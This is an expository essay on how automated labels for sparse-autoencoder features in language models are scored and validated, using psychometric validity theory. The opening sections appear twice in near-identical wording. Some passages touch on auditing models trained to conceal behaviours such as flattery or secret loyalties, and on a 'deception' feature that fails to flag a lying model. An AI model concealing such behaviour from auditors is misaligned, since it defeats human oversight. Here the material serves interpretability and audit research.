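# Validating automated natural-language labels for internal model features

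## Features, labels and how a label gets a score

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe, in ordinary words, what happens inside other language models. A language model works by turning text into numbers, many millions of them for a single page, and none of them comes with a name. Since 2023, researchers have had one model write a short description, or *label*, of what makes a given internal number rise, and then had a model, often the same one, grade the label. Examples of labels include "Arabic script", "the Golden Gate Bridge" and "online scams". Checking whether a label correctly describes its number is a measurement problem. Psychologists have long faced a similar problem, because they must show that a test score means what the test's name suggests.

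### Neurons, features and dictionaries

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, and the model uses the last layer's list to predict the next token. A *feature* is a single number that the model, or a tool attached to it, computes for each token. Its *activation* is its value on a given token or passage, and it *fires* when that value is above zero or a stated threshold.

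Neurons, the individual units of the network, are the obvious features to start with, but a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more things than it has neurons by spreading each one over a combination of neurons. This works as long as only a few of those things are present at once.

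Crowding may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several different things. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the network gets that token right and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires in two, the network always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. The second loss is lower, so training favours the neuron that fires in two situations.

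A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal state as a sum of a few features from a large set. Let $x$ be the list of numbers at one layer for one token. The SAE computes

$$f_i(x)=\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat{x}=c+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is its direction, a fixed list of numbers that the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in proportion to its activation. The weights $w_i$, the offsets $b_i$ and $c$, and the directions all come from training, which minimises

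$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The left-hand term rewards accurate reconstruction. The right-hand term penalizes every active feature, so most activations end up at zero. Neither term refers to meaning, so the features have only numbers, and someone has to find out afterwards what each one responds to, if it responds to anything a person could name.

An SAE's *dictionary* is the whole set of features it has learned. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features for a layer of 512 neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. Fewer than 300 features fired on an average token. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired over a sample of ten million tokens, leaving nearly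 twelve million to label.

People can't do that by hand. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed three interpretability researchers checking labels with purpose-built software, and found that they needed between 45 and 56 seconds per feature. At that pace, one person would need more than 200 hours to check a small dictionary of 16,384 features.

### One feature through the loop

The automated loop dates from 2023, when OpenAI had GPT-4 write and score a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. The vast majority scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8. Those results are for an early explainer working on raw neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source version for SAE features and illustrates it with a feature that is easy to follow.

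They first run the model, with its SAE attached, over ten million tokens of web text and record where each feature fires. This feature fires on passages including "were forced to retreat", "want to quickly circle back" and "and a return of responsibility".

The *explainer*, the model that writes the label, receives a selection of the passages. In their standard set-up, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct is given 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens marked and their activations listed. Its label for this feature begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and also describes the words as often signalling a return or a reversal.

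The label then goes to the *judge*, together with fresh passages, only some of which made the feature fire. The judge (a model here, but it can be a person) has to identify those passages from the label alone. In the illustration, it answers yes to a passage about needing to go back, one about the term "regression" and one about game species being driven somewhere. It answers no to a passage naming a baritone and another about students entering. The *score* is a number that measures how well the judge's answers match the feature's real activations.

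Terms vary between papers. Many authors call the label an explanation or an interpretation, and the judge a scorer. The judge here gives a yes or no for each passage. A judge that instead predicts a value for every token is called a *simulator*, and its score is usually the correlation between predicted and real activations.

One choice in the loop is which passages the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the strongest activations alone are specific but miss much of what the feature does at lower values, while labels written from the whole range can become too broad to be informative. Another choice is how to keep information from reaching the judge except through the label. Bricken and colleagues, who had Anthropic's Claude write the labels and then predict activations, designed their test so that the judge never saw a true activation of the feature. *Massive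 Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) goes further by using separate sets of articles for writing and testing labels, and by having two models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, each test the labels that the other wrote. It also adds harder non-firing passages, from places where a feature with a similar direction fires, so that a label that gets only the general topic right is less likely to pass.

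The procedure is the same when people are the judges. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read labels for features of a medical search model and predicted whether each feature would fire on a given passage. Their averaged answers were right on 27 of 30 passages and correlated at 0.81 with the real activations. The 30 features came from the 60 with the highest automated scores, so the result shows that people can use the best labels but doesn't cover ordinary ones.

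As for cost, Paulo and colleagues put the price of labelling a million features at $200. Scoring costs extra, and considerably more per feature.

### Where people meet the labels

Most readers who look up a label will do so on Neuronpedia, a public website whose search covers 50 million features and similar objects from dozens of models. A feature's page shows the passages that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it promotes, and lets visitors enter a sentence to see whether the feature fires. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* lists a further 8.6 million neurons in ten models. Large releases can be browsed on the site as soon as they come out. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), for example, supplied SAEs for every layer of every Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with a demonstration on Neuronpedia. The description of one example feature, which "seems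 to represent online scams and fraudulent emails", is worded more carefully than most labels.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a newer method that turns a model's internal numbers directly into prose. This prose describes the model's state at one moment, whereas a label applies to its feature in every text the model reads, which makes the label a much more general claim.

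Investigators also use labels in audits, when they search a model for behaviour its developers did not intend. Anthropic listed SAE features among the tools it tried out in the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. How much labels help is uncertain. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to conceal one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and gave an investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 various tools for finding it. A tool that reported the strongest SAE features on 50 general-purpose prompts helped little on any type of target model. The success rate for the whole audit doesn't show whether the labels were wrong, the labels were right but irrelevant, or the agent failed to use them. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) treats an automatic feature name as a hypothesis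 to check with held-out examples, altered prompts and causal tests.

### Interventions

A causal test of a feature requires an *intervention*, which means changing the feature's value while the model runs and observing the effect on the output. The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied is a good example, partly because a computer can identify Arabic script without human judgement. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired, which is evidence about inputs. The researchers then set the feature to zero throughout a passage (an *ablation*), and the model's predictions of Arabic-script tokens got worse. They also held the feature at its highest recorded value while the model continued the string "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", and the model produced text that matched the label. Their model had only one layer, so a feature acts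 on the output almost directly, whereas in a deep network many layers may lie between a feature and the output.

The loop described above involves no intervention, so a label can pass it without showing what the feature is for. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might signal to later layers that a capital letter is likely or might be counting sentences. Conversely, Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes the model produce words to do with reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple description. A label described as *faithful* may therefore be faithful to the feature's inputs or to its effect on the output, and the reader has to check which is meant. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between the claims that a feature predicts the sentiment of a text, that it can be used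 to steer the model's sentiment, and that it carries the model's own decision about sentiment, each of which needs its own test.

### Three questions in one score

Paulo and colleagues list several uses for a score. Practitioners can use it to judge how far to trust one label, to flag a feature that has no simple description, or to tune the explainer. Averaged over a dictionary, scores can also reveal a badly trained SAE. But a low score alone doesn't show whether the problem is the label, the feature or the scoring method. Suppose the return-and-reversal label had scored low. The label might have left out part of a clear pattern, in which case a better label would fix the problem. The feature might fire on unrelated passages, in which case no label would score well. Or the label and feature might both be fine, and the judge was weak or the test passages were badly chosen.

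A label can be accurate for a feature's strongest activations but not for most of its activations. Templeton and colleagues report that the strongest activations of their Golden Gate Bridge feature are essentially all references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, written shortly afterwards, objects that most of the feature's activations have nothing to do with the bridge. Both can be true, because weak activations may far outnumber strong ones.

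An accurate label can also describe a poor feature. One of the experts in the study by Kim and colleagues found a feature that fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had a separate feature in the dictionary. The labels were accurate, but the division between the two features was arbitrary, and nobody would have noticed this from one feature's label or score alone.

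The same study tried to estimate how often the fault lies with the feature rather than the label. Its three experts sorted a dictionary of 16,384 features from the open model Gemma 2 9B. Each feature had labels from three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), with Llama as the judge. In the experts' final tallies, 45 to 51% of the features were well explained, 43 to 46% fired on passages with no coherent pattern, and 5 to 9% had a pattern that the explainers missed. I would not rely on those percentages, because each expert judged only about a hundred features by hand and a classifier with poor accuracy extended the verdicts to the rest. But in the verdicts made by hand, each expert also blamed the feature at least twice as often as the label.

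## Features, labels and how a label gets a score

Automated interpretability is the use of language models to describe, in ordinary words, what goes on inside other language models. A language model works by turning text into numbers, many millions of them for a single page, none of which comes with a description. Since 2023, researchers have had one model write a short description, or *label*, of what makes a given internal number rise, and then had a model, often the same one, grade the label. Examples of labels include "Arabic script", "the Golden Gate Bridge" and "online scams". Checking whether a label is true of its number is a measurement problem. Psychologists have long faced a similar problem, since they must show that a test score measures what the test's name suggests.

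### Neurons, features and dictionaries

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, and the model uses the last layer's list to predict the next token. A *feature* is a single number that the network, or a tool attached to it, computes for each token. Its *activation* is the value it takes on a given token or passage, and it *fires* when that value is above zero or above a stated threshold.

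Neurons, the individual units of the network, are the obvious features to start with, but a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is that the network has to represent more things than it has neurons, so it spreads each one over a combination of neurons. This is called *superposition*, and it works as long as only a few of those things are present at once.

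Crowding may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several situations. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example with one neuron that is either on or off. There are four equally common situations, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the network gets that token right and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires in two, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires in two situations, because the loss is lower.

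A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal state as a sum of a few features from a large set. Let $x$ be the list of numbers at one layer for one token. The SAE computes

$$f_i(x)=\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat{x}=c+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is its direction, a fixed list of numbers that the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in proportion to its activation. The weights $w_i$, the offsets $b_i$ and $c$, and the directions all come from training, which minimises

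$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The left-hand term rewards accurate reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises every active feature, so most activations end up at zero. Neither term involves meaning, so the features come out numbered but unlabelled. Someone then has to find out what each one responds to, if it responds to anything a person could name.

The set of features that one SAE has learned is its *dictionary*. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features for a layer of 512 neurons. Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. On an average token, fewer than 300 features fired. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired over a sample of ten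 million tokens, which still leaves nearly twelve million to label.

Checking every label by hand is impractical. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed three interpretability researchers as they checked labels with purpose-built software. The researchers needed 45 to 56 seconds per feature. At that pace, a small dictionary of 16,384 features would take one person more than 200 hours.

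### One feature through the loop

The automated loop dates from 2023, when OpenAI had GPT-4 write and score a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. The vast majority of the labels scored poorly, though more than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8. Those scores come from an early explainer applied to raw neurons. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open-source version for SAE features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, and they illustrate it with a feature that is easy to follow.

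They first run the model, with its SAE attached, over ten million tokens of text and record where each feature fires. This feature fires in passages such as "were forced to retreat", "want to quickly circle back" and "and a return of responsibility".

The *explainer*, the model that writes the label, receives a selection of the passages. In their standard set-up, the explainer is Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and it receives 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens marked and their activations listed. The label for this feature begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and also describes the words as often signalling a return or a reversal.

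The label then goes to the *judge*, together with fresh passages, only some of which made the feature fire. The judge (a model here, but it can be a person) has to decide which ones did, using the label alone. In the illustration, it answers yes to a passage about needing to go back, one about the term "regression" and one about the movement of game species, and no to a passage naming a baritone and one about students entering. The *score* is a number that measures how well these answers match the feature's real activations.

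Many authors call the label an explanation or an interpretation, and the judge a scorer. The judge described here gives a yes or no for each passage. A judge that instead predicts the feature's activation on every token is called a *simulator*, and its score is usually the correlation between predicted and real activations.

The loop leaves several choices open. One is which passages the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest activations are specific but miss much of what the feature does at lower values, while labels based on the whole range can become too broad to be informative. Another is how to ensure that the judge learns about the feature only from the label. Bricken and colleagues, who had Anthropic's Claude write the labels and then predict activations, designed their test so that the judge never saw a true activation of the feature. *Massive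 Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses separate sets of articles for writing and testing labels, and has two models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, test each other's labels. It also adds harder non-firing passages, taken from places where a feature with a similar direction fires, so that a label that gets only the general topic right is less likely to pass.

The procedure is the same when people are the judges. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read labels for features of a medical search model and predicted whether each feature would fire on a given passage. Their averaged answers were right on 27 of 30 passages and correlated at 0.81 with the real activations. The 30 features came from the 60 with the highest automated scores, so the study shows that people can use the best labels, but it didn't test ordinary ones.

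Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million features costs $200. Scoring them costs roughly $6,000 to $7,000 per million with Llama 70B as the judge, answering simple yes-or-no questions.

### Where people meet the labels

Most readers who look up a label will use Neuronpedia, a public website whose search covers 50 million features and similar objects from dozens of models. Its *Introduction* lists another 8.6 million neurons in ten models. A feature's page shows its strongest passages and the output tokens it promotes, and lets visitors test whether a sentence makes it fire. Large releases can also be browsed there. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which supplied SAEs for every layer of every Gemma 3 model from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, has a demonstration on the site. One of its example features "seems to represent online scams and fraudulent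 emails", which is more careful wording than most labels have.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a newer method that turns a model's internal numbers directly into prose. This prose describes the model's state at one moment, whereas a label is a much more general claim because it applies to its feature in every text the model reads.

Labels are also used in audits, where investigators search a model for behaviour its developers did not intend. Anthropic listed SAE features among the tools it tried in the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. How much they help is uncertain. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to conceal one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and gave an investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 various tools for finding it. One tool, which reported the strongest SAE features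 on 50 general-purpose prompts, brought little benefit on any type of target model. The labels may have been wrong, or correct but irrelevant to the hidden behaviour, or the agent may have failed to use them. A success rate for the whole audit cannot distinguish between these explanations. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) treats an automatic feature name as a hypothesis to check against held-out examples, altered prompts and causal tests.

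### Interventions

A causal test of a feature requires an *intervention*, which means changing the feature's value while the model runs and observing the effect on the output. The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied is a good example, partly because a computer can recognise Arabic script without human judgement. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired, which is evidence about the feature's inputs. To test its effect on the output, the researchers set the feature to zero throughout a passage (an *ablation*), and the model's predictions of Arabic-script tokens got worse. They also held the feature at its highest recorded value while the model continued a string of the numbers from 1 to 10, and it produced text that matched the label. Their model had only one layer, so a feature acts on the output almost directly,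 whereas in a deep network many layers may lie between a feature and the output.

The loop described above involves no intervention, so a label can pass it without showing what the feature does in the model. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might make a capital letter more likely in the next word or might be part of a sentence counter. Conversely, Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes the model produce words to do with reputation but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it. When a paper calls a label *faithful*, the word could therefore refer to the feature's inputs or to its effect on the output, and the reader has to check which. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) distinguishes between a feature that predicts the sentiment of a text, one that serves to steer the model's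 sentiment, and one that carries the model's own decision about sentiment. Each of these claims needs its own test.

### Three questions in one score

Paulo and colleagues list several uses for a score. It can help a practitioner judge how far to trust a label, flag a feature that has no simple description, guide the tuning of the explainer, and, when averaged over a dictionary, reveal a badly trained SAE. However, a low score alone does not show whether the label is wrong, the feature is uninterpretable, or the score is a poor measure. Suppose the return-and-reversal label had scored badly. The explainer might have missed part of a clear pattern, in which case a better label would fix the problem. The feature might fire on a jumble of unrelated text that no label could describe. Or the label and feature might both be fine, and the judge was weak or the test passages were unsuitable.

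Whether a label is right can depend on which activations one counts. Templeton and colleagues report that the strongest activations of their Golden Gate Bridge feature are essentially all references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the feature's activations have nothing to do with the bridge. Both can be true, because weak activations may far outnumber strong ones. The label would then be accurate for the strongest activations but not for most of them.

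An accurate label can also describe a poor feature. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one expert found a feature that fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had a separate feature in the dictionary. The labels were accurate, but the division between the features was arbitrary, and the expert noticed this only by reading the two features' passages side by side.

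The same study tried to measure how often the feature, rather than the label, is at fault. Its three experts sorted a dictionary of 16,384 features from the open model Gemma 2 9B. Each feature had labels from three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), with Llama as the judge. In the final tallies, 45 to 51% of the features were classed as well explained, 43 to 46% as firing on passages with no coherent pattern, and only 5 to 9% as having a pattern that the explainers missed. The exact percentages are unreliable because each expert judged only about a hundred features by hand, and a classifier with poor accuracy extended the verdicts to the rest. But in the hand-made verdicts, too, each expert blamed the feature at least twice as often as the label.

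Scores were bad at catching those faulty features. Kim and colleagues also tried a rule that sorted features by automatic measures alone, and checked it on 233 features that one of the authors had classified with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The rule counted 58% of the features with no coherent pattern as well explained. This may be partly because the pass mark was an average score of 0.35, on tests where guessing would score 0.5. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses two separate checks instead of relying on one number. A model first checks whether the label fits each passage, then whether the feature has a single meaning, and is instructed to reject features that mix unrelated meanings.

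Neither check would reveal a fault in the scoring itself. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) concerns structural shortcuts in the test data, which allow a rule to earn a score without using the label. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in scores to choices in the pipeline. If that holds widely, two equally good labels in different papers may get different scores because they were tested differently.

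## What a label claims and what counts as evidence for it

Suppose an explainer reads forty passages that make a feature fire, finds con artists and forged letters, and labels the feature "deception". An auditor could later take the label to mean only that the feature fires on texts people would call deceptive, or that the model itself relies on the feature when it lies. The auditor has to choose a reading before judging whether a score of 0.8 is good evidence for the label. The table lists four readings, from weakest to strongest, with an observation that would refute each.

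| Claim | What it means for "deception" | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Response | The feature fires on texts that people call deceptive | It fires no more often on fresh deceptive passages, picked by people who have not seen the label, than on similar honest ones |
| Specificity | It fires on little else | Most of its firings fall on sarcasm, fiction, hypothetical cases, honest reports about fraud or unrelated text |
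| Transfer | It tracks deception in settings unlike those behind the label | It stays at zero on deceptive texts in another language or genre, or fires there on something else |
| Use | The model uses it when the model itself deceives | The model deceives just as much without it, and no other feature has taken over its work |

When deception is rare, a feature can respond to it reliably without being specific to it. Suppose the feature fires on 90% of deceptive passages and 1% of the others, and one passage in a thousand is deceptive. Among 100,000 passages, it fires on 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 of the rest, so about 92% of its firings are on non-deceptive passages.

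The claim about use differs in kind from the other three, which concern text that the model reads. A feature could fire on every scam email the model reads and still play no part when the model itself misleads a user, and only an intervention would reveal this.

### The network around a construct

Psychologists took up a version of this problem in the early 1950s. An employer who gives applicants a test with blocks can compare the scores with later job performance, without needing to know what the test measures. A test of anxiety proneness can't be checked this way, because no single outcome amounts to anxiety proneness. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called a postulated attribute of this kind a *construct* and asked what could justify treating a score as a measure of it.

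Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. Using the test to predict sweating requires no interpretation of what it measures. But the claim that it measures anxiety proneness needs more evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add that scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. The scores hardly correlate with social class or vocational aims, which makes academic ambition an unlikely explanation.

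Cronbach and Meehl called the laws that tie a construct to other constructs and to observations a *nomological network*. Some of these laws must involve observations, or nobody could test the construct. For "deception", the network is mostly common knowledge. People deceive by trying to make someone believe what they themselves think is false. "The cheque is in the post" is therefore deceptive if the speaker knows the cheque is still on the desk, and honest if the speaker has just posted it. If the label is correct, the feature should fire on that sentence when the preceding text describes the first situation, but not when it describes the second. A feature that merely responds to words such as "secretly" and "pretended" would not distinguish between the two situations.

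People who use a construct also have to agree on its network. If one psychologist counts only open assault as aggressiveness and another includes repressed hostility, the same data can convince one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it doesn't. People can likewise disagree about whether "deception" includes white lies, bluffing at poker or true statements chosen to mislead. When an explainer writes a one-word label, the judge has to supply the definition.

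The closest parallel to feature labelling in Cronbach and Meehl's paper is the psychopathic deviate scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Its developers derived the scale from hospital patients with one particular diagnosis, and what high scores meant in other people became clear only later. Groups with high scores included Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, high-school dropouts, and nurses whose supervisors described them as unafraid of mental patients. Cronbach and Meehl challenged readers to write a brief description that covered both the hunters and the actors. An explainer does much the same task when it labels a feature from forty assorted passages.

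Summarising what a set of examples has in common involves guessing, because the summary implies how examples nobody has seen yet will behave. A feature label is a summary of this kind. If a feature is labelled "deception" on the basis of forty passages, the label implies how the feature will respond to millions of others. A list of the forty passages would avoid the risk of a wrong prediction, but it would be useless for understanding how the feature responds to new text. Correct predictions about very different kinds of text support the label more than the same number of correct predictions about scam emails alone.

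When a prediction fails, the label, the theory behind the prediction, or the experiment may be wrong. Suppose researchers increase the activation of the "deception" feature and the model lies no more than before. The feature may not represent deception. It may represent deception in what the model reads, in which case the researchers were wrong to expect an effect on the model's own honesty. Or they may have increased the activation too little, or in the wrong layer. Researchers can respond by changing the label, for instance to "deception in business emails". Cronbach and Meehl allow such changes but require new data for each one, because otherwise the new label may fit only the quirks of the old sample.

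At best, they hoped for upper and lower bounds on the share of score variance that comes from the construct, rather than one definitive number. Their example is a creativity test, with creativity defined as independent of knowledge. If scores correlate at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variance is irrelevant, which leaves at most 84% for creativity. If they correlate at 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for creativity, then 0.60² = 36% is a lower bound, though a tentative one because the test and the task might share something other than creativity. The same arithmetic would work for a "deception" label, with ratings of sarcasm in place of arithmetic knowledge and ratings of deceptiveness in place of the laboratory task. The range from 36% to 84% is wide, and a single score may not show that much uncertainty.

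### What is hidden and what is not

Researchers can compute a feature's activation directly, but what it means is uncertain. The activation comes from a known formula, so anyone with the model and the SAE can compute it for any text and get the same number, apart from rounding. Researchers can also set it to zero. Psychologists can't observe a trait such as anxiety proneness or set it to zero, and have to infer it from answers and behaviour, which also vary with mood, chance and circumstances.

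Psychologists also usually start with a trait and build a test for it, whereas interpretability researchers start with a feature that training has produced and look for something its activation might measure. Because nobody designed the feature to test for a trait such as deception, it has not failed as a test if it has no simple meaning.

Some labels still refer to things that can't be observed directly. People can misjudge whether a text is deceptive, because that depends on what its author believed. It is even harder to establish whether a model is deceiving someone, because that depends on the model's internal processes, which the label was supposed to reveal. With SAE features, it is also unclear whether the feature belongs to the model. The feature's activation can be measured exactly, but the SAE created the feature, and another SAE trained on the same model might produce different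 ones. A label can therefore describe a feature perfectly even if the model never uses it.

### One judgement with six aspects

By the 1980s, many testers treated validity as a choice among three types, showing that a test's content was relevant, that its scores predicted some criterion, or that it measured a construct. In *Validity* (1987), Messick argued that there is only one type, construct validity, and that it needs several lines of evidence. His summary, *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), describes validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. This judgement is about what the scores mean, so the same test can support one interpretation and not another.

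Messick named two threats to validity. In *construct underrepresentation*, the test is too narrow to cover the whole construct. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. This can make a test too hard for some people, as when a history exam demands advanced reading skills, or too easy, as when the format of a question reveals the answer.

Both threats apply twice in automated labelling because it involves two measurements. An auditor treats the feature's activation as a measure of deception, and a researcher treats the label's score as a measure of how well the label fits the feature. The activation is too narrow a measure if the feature fires only on scams, and it carries irrelevant variance if long sentences also raise it. The score is too narrow if all the test passages come from the feature's strongest activations. It can also be unfairly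 low because a 32-token passage rarely shows what a speaker believed, so even a perfect judge may be unable to tell whether "The cheque is in the post" is a lie. It can be unfairly high if the test items contain clues that let the judge succeed without the label.

Messick divides the overall judgement of validity into six aspects. The *content* aspect concerns whether the test items are relevant to the construct and represent all of it. To test the label "deception", a researcher would first have to decide what counts as deception, then sample from all its kinds, such as perjury, phishing, flattery and half-truths. Passages chosen because the feature fires on them cannot provide this sample, since they leave out every kind of deception that the feature does not fire on.

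The *substantive* aspect is about process. Psychologists ask people to think aloud, or track their eyes, to check that they solve a problem the way the theory predicts. For the feature, pairs of stories like the two about the cheque can help show whether it responds to the gap between what a speaker believes and what they say, or only to vocabulary.

The *structural* aspect requires the scoring to match how the construct is organised. Deception occurs in an exchange between people, but each activation is for a single token, so someone has to choose how to combine activations into a verdict on a passage. If any firing counts, the longer an honest letter is, the more likely it is to be called deceptive by accident. Averaging the activations can miss one decisive lie among hundreds of harmless words.

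*Generalizability* is the extent to which scores keep the same meaning across tasks, settings, occasions and raters. It includes the transfer claim and reliability, which here means whether a second run of the explainer and judge would give the same result. The *external* aspect covers how scores relate to other measures. A "deception" feature should correlate with people's ratings of deceptiveness, and much less with their ratings of sarcasm or hostility. The multitrait-multimethod matrix extends this comparison to several features and methods at once.

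The last aspect, the *consequential* one, concerns what follows from interpreting and using the scores. Messick included the values that a construct's name carries. "Deception" sounds more like an accusation than "talk of secrets and forgery", even if both labels predict the same activations equally well, and a reader who sees "deception" beside a model's answer may conclude that the model lied. In Messick's view, bad consequences do not by themselves make an interpretation invalid. For example, if an accurate alarm delays a product, whether the delay was worth it is a policy question. But if auditors clear a dangerous model because its "deception" feature stayed at zero, and that feature only ever responded to scam emails, the harm comes from underrepresentation. It therefore counts against the label's validity.

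### A chain of inferences

A researcher with a limited budget still has to decide which of the six aspects to examine first. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that the testing literature explained how to collect each kind of evidence but not which kind to collect. Validators could therefore pick whatever was convenient and make progress without knowing whether it was in the right direction.

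Kane's remedy is to write down the whole argument from a score to a conclusion, including its assumptions, and to test the most doubtful parts. His example is an algebra test that sends low scorers to a remedial course and the rest to calculus. The obvious assumptions are that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the algebra it requires, and that the pass mark is in the right place. Less obvious ones are that the remedial course works and that students who passed would gain little from taking it. If the remedial course teaches nothing, the placement system fails even if the test measures algebra accurately.

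A typical argument for the "deception" label uses four of the kinds of inference that Kane distinguished. Suppose a judge given the label sorts 80% of new passages correctly.

1. *Generalisation:* it would do about as well on other passages from the same collection.
2. *Extrapolation:* it would also do well on different material, such as the model's conversations with users.
3. *Theory-based inference:* the best explanation of this success is that the feature represents deception.
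4. *Decision:* auditors should therefore treat the feature as an alarm.

The argument's weakest assumption, which the list omits, is that the model uses the same feature when it deceives as when it reads about other people deceiving. The argument depends on this because auditors want to catch the model's own deceptions. Testing the label on another ten thousand web passages would strengthen the generalisation, which few people would dispute, but would provide no evidence for that assumption.

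### Does deception have to be a real attribute?

For Messick and Kane, validity depends on how well evidence supports an interpretation. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, objected that this replaces a question about the world with one about our knowledge of it. In their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. In a related paper, *Validity and Truth*, they argue that validity depends on whether the proposition "Scores on test X measure attribute Y" is true, and that what would make it true depends on what one means by "measure".

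Some labels meet this standard easily. Arabic script exists, and changing a text from Latin to Arabic script changes the activation of the feature that Bricken and colleagues studied. "Deception" is harder to establish on both counts. The word may cover several different things that share no single attribute. And although the text causes the activation, that doesn't show which property of the text is responsible. Suppose most of the fraud in a collection of documents is written in legal language. A feature that responds to legal language will then correlate with deception, and the label "deception" may score well on every passage from that collection. The label is still wrong on the causal definition, because the feature responds to the legal language, and so the label will fail on a lie told in plain words.

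A label can be useful without any claim about what exists. Take the feature from the earlier calculation, which fires on 90 deceptive passages and 999 others out of 100,000. Most of its firings are false alarms, but an auditor who reads only those 1,089 passages finds 90 of the 100 deceptive ones. Deceptive passages are about eighty times more common there than in the whole collection. To justify using the label this way, the auditor needs evidence about how often the feature is right, not evidence that the model has anything like a concept of deception. This fits Cronbach and Meehl's position that one validates "a principle for making inferences" and not a test.

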